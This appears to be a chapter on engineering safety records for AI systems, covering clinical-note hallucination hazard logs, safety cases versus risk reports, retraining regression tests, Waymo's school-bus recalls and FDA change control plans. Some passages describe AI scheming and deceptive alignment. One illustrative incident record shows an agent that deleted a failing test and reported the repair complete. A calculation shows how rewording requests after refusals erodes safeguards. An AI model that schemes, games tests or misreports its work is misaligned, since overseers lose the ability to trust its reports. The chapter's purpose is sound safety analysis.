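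Published rates from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risk to patients.

### What the prompt changes achieved

Asgari and colleagues used the error counts to improve the prompts. The table gives two of their comparisons, with 25 notes on each side.

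| Error | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 | Experiment 6 | Experiment 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | Not stated | 2 |
| All hallucinations | 9 | Not stated | 4 | 3 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 61 | 0 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 130 | 54 |

The better prompts contain detailed rules on style. Under these rules, the model must list each medicine with its dose, frequency and purpose, record whether the patient has allergies, preserve quantities and include every important negative finding, such as the absence of fever. The prompt for experiment 3 instead contained a warning that every decision was "life or death". Several instructions changed at once, so the counts don't show which changes helped.

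The fall in omissions is convincing. If both prompts in the first comparison were equally good and errors were independent, a split of 24 to 10 or better would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The reported 75% reduction in major hallucinations could easily be luck, because a split of 4 to 1 or better would occur 19% of the time.

The researchers also tuned the prompts on the same consultations they used to measure the improvement. The results of experiment 11 are therefore development results, and a safety case would need new transcripts. Even taken at face value, a result of no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with major omissions in up to 11% of notes.

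Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best configurations make fewer errors than doctors, who made one error and four omissions per note in an earlier study. In their own comparison, however, notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. For a hazard log, the number and kind of errors that remain matter more than the comparison with doctors.

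### One finding as a hazard-log entry

Asgari and colleagues then rated risk as medical device certification does, by combining severity with likelihood. Their severity scale runs from "minor", such as a brief upset for one patient, through "significant", "considerable" and "major" to "catastrophic". The death of one patient is major, and the death of several is catastrophic. However, the study also calls a hallucination "major" if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. An engineer who copied that label into the severity column could rate an error that changes a blood test as severely as a patient's death.

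The likelihood scale is based on the share of outputs that contain the error. Under 1% is "very low", 10% to 60% is "medium", and over 90% is "very high". An experiment with 25 notes can't support the lowest rating. One error would be a rate of 4%, and even with no errors the upper limit on the rate is 11%, which is in the medium range. A team would need about 300 notes without the error to show a rate below 1%.

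The scale can also give a low likelihood rating to a product that produces many errors because it writes many notes. If a group of surgeries produces 1,000 notes a week and 0.9% contain a dangerous error, there are nine such notes a week, but the rating is still one that the study defines as a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. The number of patients harmed depends on how often doctors correct the notes and how often uncorrected errors matter, neither of which the study measured.

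Of the 191 hallucinations, 56 were negations, in which the note negates something that came up in the consultation. Asgari and colleagues consider these the most concerning type. Negations appeared mostly in the plan section, which often contains instructions to colleagues or the patient. The entry below uses the paper's figures, but its example, severity and controls are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
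|---|---|
| Function | Draft the plan section of a consultation note |
| Hazard | The patient or a colleague follows an instruction that the doctor never gave |
| Failure condition | The plan contradicts the consultation, for example "stop the blood thinner" instead of "continue" |
| Cause | Not established |
| Effect | The patient stops a medicine that prevents strokes |
| Severity | Major, because one patient could die or suffer permanent disability |
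| Likelihood | 56 negations in 450 notes, so at most 12% of notes, across all configurations and sections and before any correction; not yet measured for the final prompt |
| Controls | The doctor compares every instruction in the plan with the transcript; the product copies medicines from the existing record |
| Verification | New transcripts with the final prompt; a trial in which doctors proofread notes with planted negations |
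| Residual risk | Unknown until the proofreading trial |

The severity would drop to minor if the medicine were a skin cream. The log can have a separate entry for each type of medicine, or one entry rated for the worst credible case. An average rating wouldn't work because it would be wrong for both patients.

Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) tried to make such ratings more consistent in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, which adapted failure mode and effects analysis to clinical summaries. Eight experts defined 14 failure modes and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability, and reviewers applied them to 36 discharge summaries from the Geneva University Hospitals. By the second round, agreement was moderate to substantial on which failure had occurred and good on its severity and detectability. This suggests that clinicians can share a vocabulary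 for free-text errors. The summaries came from only four patients, though, so the study is weak evidence of how often each failure happens.

User feedback can reveal failure modes but not how often they occur. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), wrong medication names, doses or instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments that clinicians submitted. Nobody knows how many errors went unreported, and clinicians can't report errors they don't notice. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* is more useful for proofreading because it found that the products most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and patient-reported symptoms, and that invented diagnoses could look plausible.

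### Removing the hazardous function

Sometimes the best control to enter in a hazard record is to stop using the model for the task. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for several Taiwanese hospitals in which a model prepared notes for the next shift. During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers first instructed it to use only the values provided and required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still judged the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They continued to use it to summarise radiology and examination reports.

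The decision follows Salay and Czarnecki's advice for cars, which was to program whatever engineers can fully specify. A temperature has one correct value, and ordinary software can copy it without error. The hospital could use this remedy because it knew exactly which task was dangerous and didn't need the model for that task.

### What developers of general-purpose models already publish

The developer of a general-purpose model can't go through its tasks one by one in this way, because the same model may write a consultation note, repair a program or answer a question about chemistry. Developers still publish a good deal about the model's dangers. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do, and release system cards, which describe a model's risks and the measures against them.

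In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, compare developers' evaluations, safety articles and system cards with the practice of safety engineers. They think developers are in some ways well placed to keep hazard logs, because this material already identifies risks and mitigations. What AI researchers call a threat model resembles what safety engineers call a hazardous event. Releasing a model with known weaknesses resembles accepting residual risk, although safety engineers would expect a named risk owner to make that decision and to document every action taken to reduce the risk.

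OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A model schemes when it pursues its own aims while hiding them from people. Feakins and colleagues use this result as an example and read it as an implicit argument for risk reduction. The table compares the claim with the fields of a hazard record to show how much of a complete record it provides. The right-hand column gives illustrative entries for one use.

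| Field | What the claim supplies | What the record would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Function | None | A stated use, such as an agent that maintains a bank's software |
| Failure condition | Scheming | Something a tester can observe, such as reporting a test as passed that the agent never ran |
| Effect and severity | None | Faulty payments, and how many customers they affect |
| Likelihood | Over 10% before the training, under 1% after it | How often the agent has an opportunity, and how often this leads to harm |
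| Control | Deliberative alignment | A control outside the model, such as a separate program that runs the tests again |
| Verification | The developers' evaluations | Tests that resemble the bank's work |
| Residual risk | The scheming that remains | The person who accepts it, and why |

The claim is strongest on likelihood and control, but even the likelihood has to be converted from a rate per opportunity to a frequency in use. Suppose the bank gives the agent 100,000 tasks a day, and 1 in 1,000 offers an opportunity like those in the evaluations. If the agent schemes in 1% of those opportunities, it schemes about once a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the missing rows, which the developer can't fill in without knowing how the agent will be used.

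Some rows are missing because of a choice about which harms to count. Feakins and colleagues note that an influential proposal for AI safety cases, by Clymer and others, covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The clinical scale starts with an inconvenience to one patient. An NHS log would therefore include a model that flatters users and worsens somebody's mental illness, but a safety case of the kind Clymer proposes would not. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes hazardous only once the damage reaches the threshold. In conventional practice it does not, because engineers record a hazard before rating its severity.

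### Why derived requirements are missing

Feakins and colleagues consider setting derived safety requirements one of the most significant challenges for advanced AI. In other industries, engineers derive the requirements for their own product from obligations in regulations and standards, but Feakins and colleagues find no equivalent for general-purpose models.

Some language model developers define their own safety levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues compare these with safety integrity levels, the general form of the ASIL ratings for cars. An integrity level sets how much a safety function must reduce a risk, whereas the developers' levels specify, as part of voluntary commitments, which capabilities require safeguards. Feakins and colleagues suggest industry standards for the individual hazards behind each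 level.

Standards would help, but they wouldn't supply the numbers. ISO 26262 doesn't contain the 0.66 m limit for the lane-centring car either. Engineers derived it from the width of the lane and the car, and nothing similar constrains a chatbot. An attempt to derive a requirement for one hazard shows where the difficulty lies. The hazard is that the model helps somebody to carry out a biological attack, and every figure is hypothetical:

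1. Society tolerates a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year that the model contributes to such an attack.
2. Each year, 10,000 people ask for dangerous help.
3. If the model helps, 1 person in 10,000 succeeds in an attack.
4. The model may therefore help at most 1 in 1,000 of them, since 10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000.

Pai could take the corresponding figures for the No Entry sign from the aircraft's safety assessment and the way it taxies. For a language model, nobody has agreed on the first figure, and the other two are guesses about criminals. A standards body could settle the first, but the other two, and therefore the requirement, could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

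The people in step 2 can also react to the model by rewording a request after a refusal, whereas a stop sign doesn't change in response to the detector. If each person makes up to 100 independent attempts, and the model complies with 1 attempt in 1,000, about 9.5% of them eventually get help. The yearly probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. A requirement on single answers is therefore not enough against a persistent user, and the developer needs one for the whole series of attempts, much as the lane-centring car needed one for a run of frames.

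Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity in the risk calculation seems to be infinite. They turn to the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the risk owner stop when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth more than any finite cost, so the owner could never stop. Somebody first has to make a political decision about what probability is tolerable.

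Requirements are much easier to derive when a product built on a language model has a fixed task. Tetteh and colleagues used their tool, which drafts hazard analyses, to analyse the tool itself. One hazard it found was that details from an earlier session could leak into the current one and mix up the hazards of two systems. An engineer could turn this hazard into a testable requirement that the tool shall not use any text from an earlier session. The published hazard table links each hazard to the losses it threatens and grades it for confidence, but has no column for likelihood. A hurried reader could mistake a "HIGH" in the confidence column for a likelihood rating.

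### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Some AI researchers think that developers shouldn't borrow these documents at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt, whose 2025 essay argues that transparency should focus on risk reports instead of safety cases. Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm how people reason about the evidence, and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. A team writing an argument for safety already knows the conclusion it needs, while a team writing a risk report can conclude that the risk is high.

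Bowen and colleagues (2025) propose that companies publish evaluations of each model before and after adding safeguards. They fear that a developer using a safety case could present one convincing argument for one version of the model and then stop testing. The two results correspond closely to the initial and residual risk in a clinical hazard log. Comparing them would also show how much the model's safety depends on safeguards that a determined user might get around.

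Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms describe bad safety cases. Safety engineers call a document that merely confirms a decision "paper safety", and they expect a proper case to develop with the product from the first design decisions to retirement. Much of the existing work on AI safety cases falls short of that standard, because it argues that a finished model is safe since tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of many earlier design decisions, and testing is only one step. Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. They therefore share some of the doubts about treating a general-purpose model as a collection of components.

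Their own example has weaknesses too. Its top claim, that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", depends on controlling two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that these are two of many possible events, so even complete evidence that both are controlled wouldn't establish the top claim. The example also sets no thresholds, so an assessor has no basis for rejecting it.

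Greenblatt's objection is persuasive for the model as a whole. Without a fixed function or an agreed tolerable risk, there is little basis for arguing that the model is acceptably safe, and an honest estimate of the danger is more useful. But a risk report can't replace a particular product's hazard log, because it doesn't cover who reads the output or what happens when the output is wrong. A hospital that builds a note-writing tool on a general-purpose model could use the developer's risk report as a car maker uses a list of "known insufficiencies", and enter each relevant weakness in the hospital's DCB0160 hazard log with a severity, a control and a test.

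## Keeping the documents true after deployment

A hospital's hazard log for a note-writing product describes the tested version of the model. If the supplier retrains the model, the hazards and their severities stay the same, but every error rate in the log belongs to a model the hospital no longer uses. Engineers then have to measure those rates again, whereas after most patches to ordinary software they can work out which records are in doubt.

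### Which records survive retraining

The battery estimator's correction for ageing was one added rule. A reviewer can compare the old code with the new and follow the traceability links from the changed lines to requirements and tests. Patches can have unexpected effects, but the reviewer can at least look up which other functions use the changed value.

Retraining usually changes most of the weights at once. An engineer can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but none of the differences corresponds to a condition such as "aged batteries" or "pedestrians at dusk". The size of the change also doesn't show how much the model's behaviour has changed. Doubling all the weights and offsets that feed a layer of ReLUs, and halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves every output the same. A tiny change can alter the answer for any input whose two best scores were almost equal.

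| Record | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard, effect and severity | Still valid |
| Requirements on the model | Still valid, unless engineers based them on the old network's errors |
| Data requirements | Still valid, but the team has to check the new dataset against them |
| Test results and failure rates | Valid only for the old network |
| Proofs and lists of corrections | Valid only for the old network |
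| Known insufficiencies | Some may have gone and others appeared |
| Settings of trackers and monitors | In doubt, because engineers chose them to suit the old network's errors |

### Regression tests by slice

A regression test checks that what worked before a change still works after it. For a network, the most informative test runs the old and new versions on the same images and counts the results that changed in each slice. In this hypothetical example, a team has retrained the pedestrian detector with more images of parked vans at dusk.

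| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed by old network | Missed by new network | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly behind a parked van at dusk | 400 | 68 (17%) | 32 (8%) | 44 | 8 |
| Running children | 400 | 20 (5%) | 36 (9%) | 8 | 24 |
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 0 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 19,150 | 1,909 (10.0%) | 1,897 (9.9%) | 212 | 200 |
| All | 20,000 | 2,000 (10.0%) | 1,970 (9.9%) | 264 | 234 |

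The retraining fixed the targeted failure mode and slightly raised overall recall, but the new network misses almost twice as many running children. If both networks were equally good at detecting children, a split of 24 to 8 or worse would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

The wheelchair users are harder to judge. Both changes went the wrong way, but that happens by chance one time in four, so an ordinary significance test finds no problem. For a safety decision, the burden of proof should be the other way round, with the team showing that the new network is not much worse. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If l pedestrians are newly missed, g are newly found and n are in the slice, an approximate upper limit on the increase in the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is

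(l − g)/n + 1.645 · √(l + g − (l − g)²/n) / n

For the wheelchair users, this gives about 9 percentage points. A team that tolerates an increase of at most 2 points would have to test more wheelchair users before releasing the network.

The 200 newly missed pedestrians in the "everyone else" row may share a property that nobody has named, and the team can run slice discovery to look for one. It can also retrain the network on the old data from a different random starting point. If that produces about as many new misses, most of the 200 probably come from the randomness of training and not from the added images.

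### From changed data to affected requirements

Impact analysis is the search for everything that a change could affect. For a retrained network, it starts with the data:

1. The team records what changed, including images, labels, loss function, preprocessing and software versions. Suppose it added 5,000 dusk images to a training set of 100,000 that already had 5,000.
2. It checks the data requirements again. The share of dusk images has risen from 5% to 9.5%, which may violate a requirement on balance.
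3. It follows the traceability links from the dusk images to the requirements for low light, and from these to the hazard log entries. These entries need new likelihoods, and the team may need new verification data to measure them.
4. It reruns the tests for all other requirements too, because every slice depends on the same weights.
5. It lists the software that uses the network's output and tests each function again with the new network.

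The links help the team decide where to collect more test data, but the team can't use them to justify leaving out a test. The last step is easy to neglect because the other functions haven't changed. A recall of driverless cars shows how a change to one part can turn an old, apparently harmless function into a hazard.

### A recall over stopped school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in the United States, where drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a media report about one Waymo car. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car had "failed to stop and remain stopped" for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar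 incidents had probably already happened.

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December and described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The middle column of the table summarises that report.

| Item | Waymo's description | What a hazard log would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cars stopped or stopping for a school bus "would proceed again" before it had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm | How often this happened per encounter |
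| Cause | The car wrongly concluded that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle | Why tests before the release didn't reveal this |
| Population | 3,067 vehicles, 100% of them with the defect | The number of buses these cars met |
| Effect | A higher risk of collision than if the car stayed put; no collisions and 12 citations | A severity rating for hitting a child |
| Remedy | New software that no longer puts getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus | Whether anything else could make the car drive on |
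| Test of the remedy | "Successful validation" | The scenes, the number of trials and the pass criterion |

The figure of 100% is typical of software because every car with the same release has the same defect, whereas a supplier's batch of faulty bolts ends up in only some cars.

The fault arose when a release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and with the new predictions it sometimes made a waiting car drive past the bus. Waymo doesn't mention whether the change involved retraining a network, but retraining can have the same kind of effect. An engineer who listed every feature that used the predictions would have found this one, and a stopped school bus is an obvious scene in which to test it.

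Waymo's fleet monitoring found the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. In October, engineers noticed these events becoming more frequent and identified the behaviour. Waymo installed the correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. The description of the test is too short to support any failure rate.

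### The behaviour after the fix

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin again passed a school bus that was picking up students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

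The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause, but in this event a human assistant gave the car a wrong answer, whereas the recall report described a mistaken prediction that the car was blocking the bus. Waymo had described the defect by its mechanism, and a remedy for that mechanism can work perfectly and still leave the hazard in place. NHTSA's description, failing to stop and remain stopped, covers both events. A hazard log should therefore have one entry for the hazard and list the mistaken prediction and the assistant's wrong answer as separate causes, each with its own control.

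In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. The behaviour therefore recurred, but the fix may still have reduced it, because the period after the update is much longer. For example, if there had been 45 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 55 in the 50 weeks afterwards, the average would have fallen from 5 a week to 1.1. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

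Even the public counts don't match. Waymo reported 12 citations in connection with the defect. Topka's (2025) email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, mentioned 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented, and Claims Journal adds six from Atlanta. Citations, violations recorded by bus cameras and events with a particular cause are different things, so each figure needs its definition beside it.

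Waymo has filed further recalls in 2026, and some of the behaviours resemble one another:

- In May, the defect was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane it might not be able to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records only an interim remedy.
- In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports.
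- In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice on one day. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals.

The June recall and one of the November recalls both concern cars on closed roads. The police-signal and school-bus cases are also similar, because in both a car drove on when it should have waited. The causes may be unrelated, but a safety engineer is more likely to notice these similarities and ask about them if the records are grouped by hazard than if each recall is treated as a separate software defect.

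### Monitors and indicators

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That figure can be correct even if the cars handle school buses badly, because encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving. To find out whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds, engineers need to measure it directly.

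Engineers can use a described failure mode to design a runtime monitor or a safety performance indicator. A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and intervenes to protect people in the current encounter. A safety performance indicator uses evidence accumulated across the whole fleet to measure a quantity tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt.

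A monitor usually has to react to the conditions in which the model fails, because it can't detect the error itself. A car that has missed a pedestrian behind a parked van can still detect the van and the poor light, and slow down. The monitor's trigger comes from the written description of the failure mode, which is a good reason to write that description in terms a sensor can measure. For school buses, a few lines of ordinary code could keep the car stationary from when it detects flashing lights or a stop arm until it detects that the signals have ended, regardless of the planning software's output or a remote assistant's judgement. This works only if the car detects the signals. Monitors also make mistakes. For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector kept rejecting the road worker.

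The following indicator is illustrative, since Waymo's recall report gives no threshold for its own monitoring.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car passes a school bus with active signals in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters |
| Indicator | Number of such passes per school week |
| Exposure | 2,000 encounters a week, so at most 2 passes expected |
| Threshold | 6 passes in a week |
| Action | Stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times; reopen the claim in the safety case |

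The threshold comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent rare events occur. If the expected number is μ, the probability of k or more events is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) · μⁱ / i!, for i = 0 to k − 1

With μ = 2 and k = 6, the probability is 1.7%, so a fleet that just meets the claim would set off a false alarm about once in 60 school weeks. A threshold of 4 would set one off about every seven weeks, and people would soon learn to ignore it. If a bad release quadruples the rate, a threshold of 6 has an 81% chance of detecting it in the first week. A doubling would take nearly five weeks to detect on average. The fleet should therefore have a second indicator for slow changes, and somebody should investigate each pass anyway.

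How the team counts violations matters as much as the threshold. In the January incident, the remote assistant decided that the bus had no active signals. A log based on this answer would have shown no violation and perhaps no encounter. The team needs to count both violations and encounters from an independent source, such as the cameras on the buses or a random sample of recordings that people review. Encounters are included because a car that doesn't recognise a bus won't count it.

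Citations are a poor indicator because the first known event didn't lead to one, and whether a later event does depends on whether a camera or police officer catches it. Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo said in November 2026 it had received no citations since March. This is weaker evidence than eight months without a citation would usually be, because few school buses run during the summer holidays.

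### Plans that authorise retraining in advance

US medical-device law lets manufacturers agree on changes with the regulator before making them. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the planned changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without seeking another authorisation. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022. The current guidance for devices with AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a December 2024 version.

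A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes, and the impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks. In the 2024 version, the FDA asks that the modification protocol, the longest part, cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates, with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from other hospitals. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

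The guidance illustrates the rules with hypothetical devices. One monitors a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level in intensive care, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without lowering its sensitivity (the recall for unstable patients) by more than a stated margin. The table shows how the FDA would treat this and other changes.

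| Change | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained alarm has fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity is within the margin | No | The plan lists the change, and the tests passed |
| Retrained alarm can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this | Yes | The plan includes neither the claim nor tests for it |
| Ventilator software retrained for patients with one condition, as planned, but with a different reference standard for the right answer | Yes | The manufacturer departed from the protocol |
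| Skin-lesion software retrained for heat-sensitive cameras | Yes | The plan covers only ordinary cameras that meet a minimum specification |

The FDA doesn't specify the numbers, but the formula for the wheelchair users can also be applied to the alarm. Suppose the margin allows sensitivity to fall by up to 2 percentage points. The team replays 1,000 recorded episodes, and the new version misses 10 that the original detected and detects 8 that the original missed. At 95% confidence, sensitivity has fallen by at most 0.9 points, so the device passes. With only 100 episodes, if the new version misses one that the original detected and detects one that it missed, the two versions have the same score. But sensitivity could still have fallen by up to 2.3 points at the same confidence level, so the device fails. To retrain often, a manufacturer therefore needs a steady supply of new test cases.

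In the example, the manufacturer also compares each retrained version with the original device, not with the previous version. If each update were allowed to lose 2 points against the one before, five updates could lose 10 points without failing a test.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for later changes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission, and that under the 2024 version, departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell.

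Before anybody retrains the model, such a plan specifies which tests to repeat, which no comparison of weights can do. But the plan helps only if it lists the right tests. A plan for Waymo's prediction software would have prevented the problem with the school buses only if somebody had included a stopped bus among the test scenes. This is also why the FDA asks manufacturers how they will monitor devices after an update and respond to previously unrecognised risks.

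### Incident records without a known cause

Monitoring will sometimes reveal behaviour that nobody can explain. OpenAI has published cases from 2026 in which its AI agents misbehaved, including some without a satisfying explanation. A record of unexplained behaviour can still be useful if it separates what people observed from what they suspect. Aviation's open problem reports serve a similar purpose for known defects. In the illustrative record below, an agent that repairs software deleted a failing test instead of correcting the error.

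| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent deleted the test and reported the repair as complete |
| Conditions | Model version, full instructions, the agent's permissions, and a log from a separate program |
| Reproduction | 300 repeats of the same task, no further deletions |
| Likelihood | At most 1% for this task, at 95% confidence; unknown for others |
| Cause | Not established; unclear instructions suspected, but clearer ones not yet tested |
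| Control | The agent can no longer delete tests |
| Status | Open; the owner reviews it after every new model version |

The control doesn't depend on the cause, so it is more reliable than instructing the agent to behave better. The agent's own account of its reasons doesn't belong in the cause field unless an experiment supports it. Retraining the model until the behaviour disappears wouldn't justify closing the record. With no deletions in 300 repeats before retraining, another 300 without one afterwards wouldn't show whether retraining helped.
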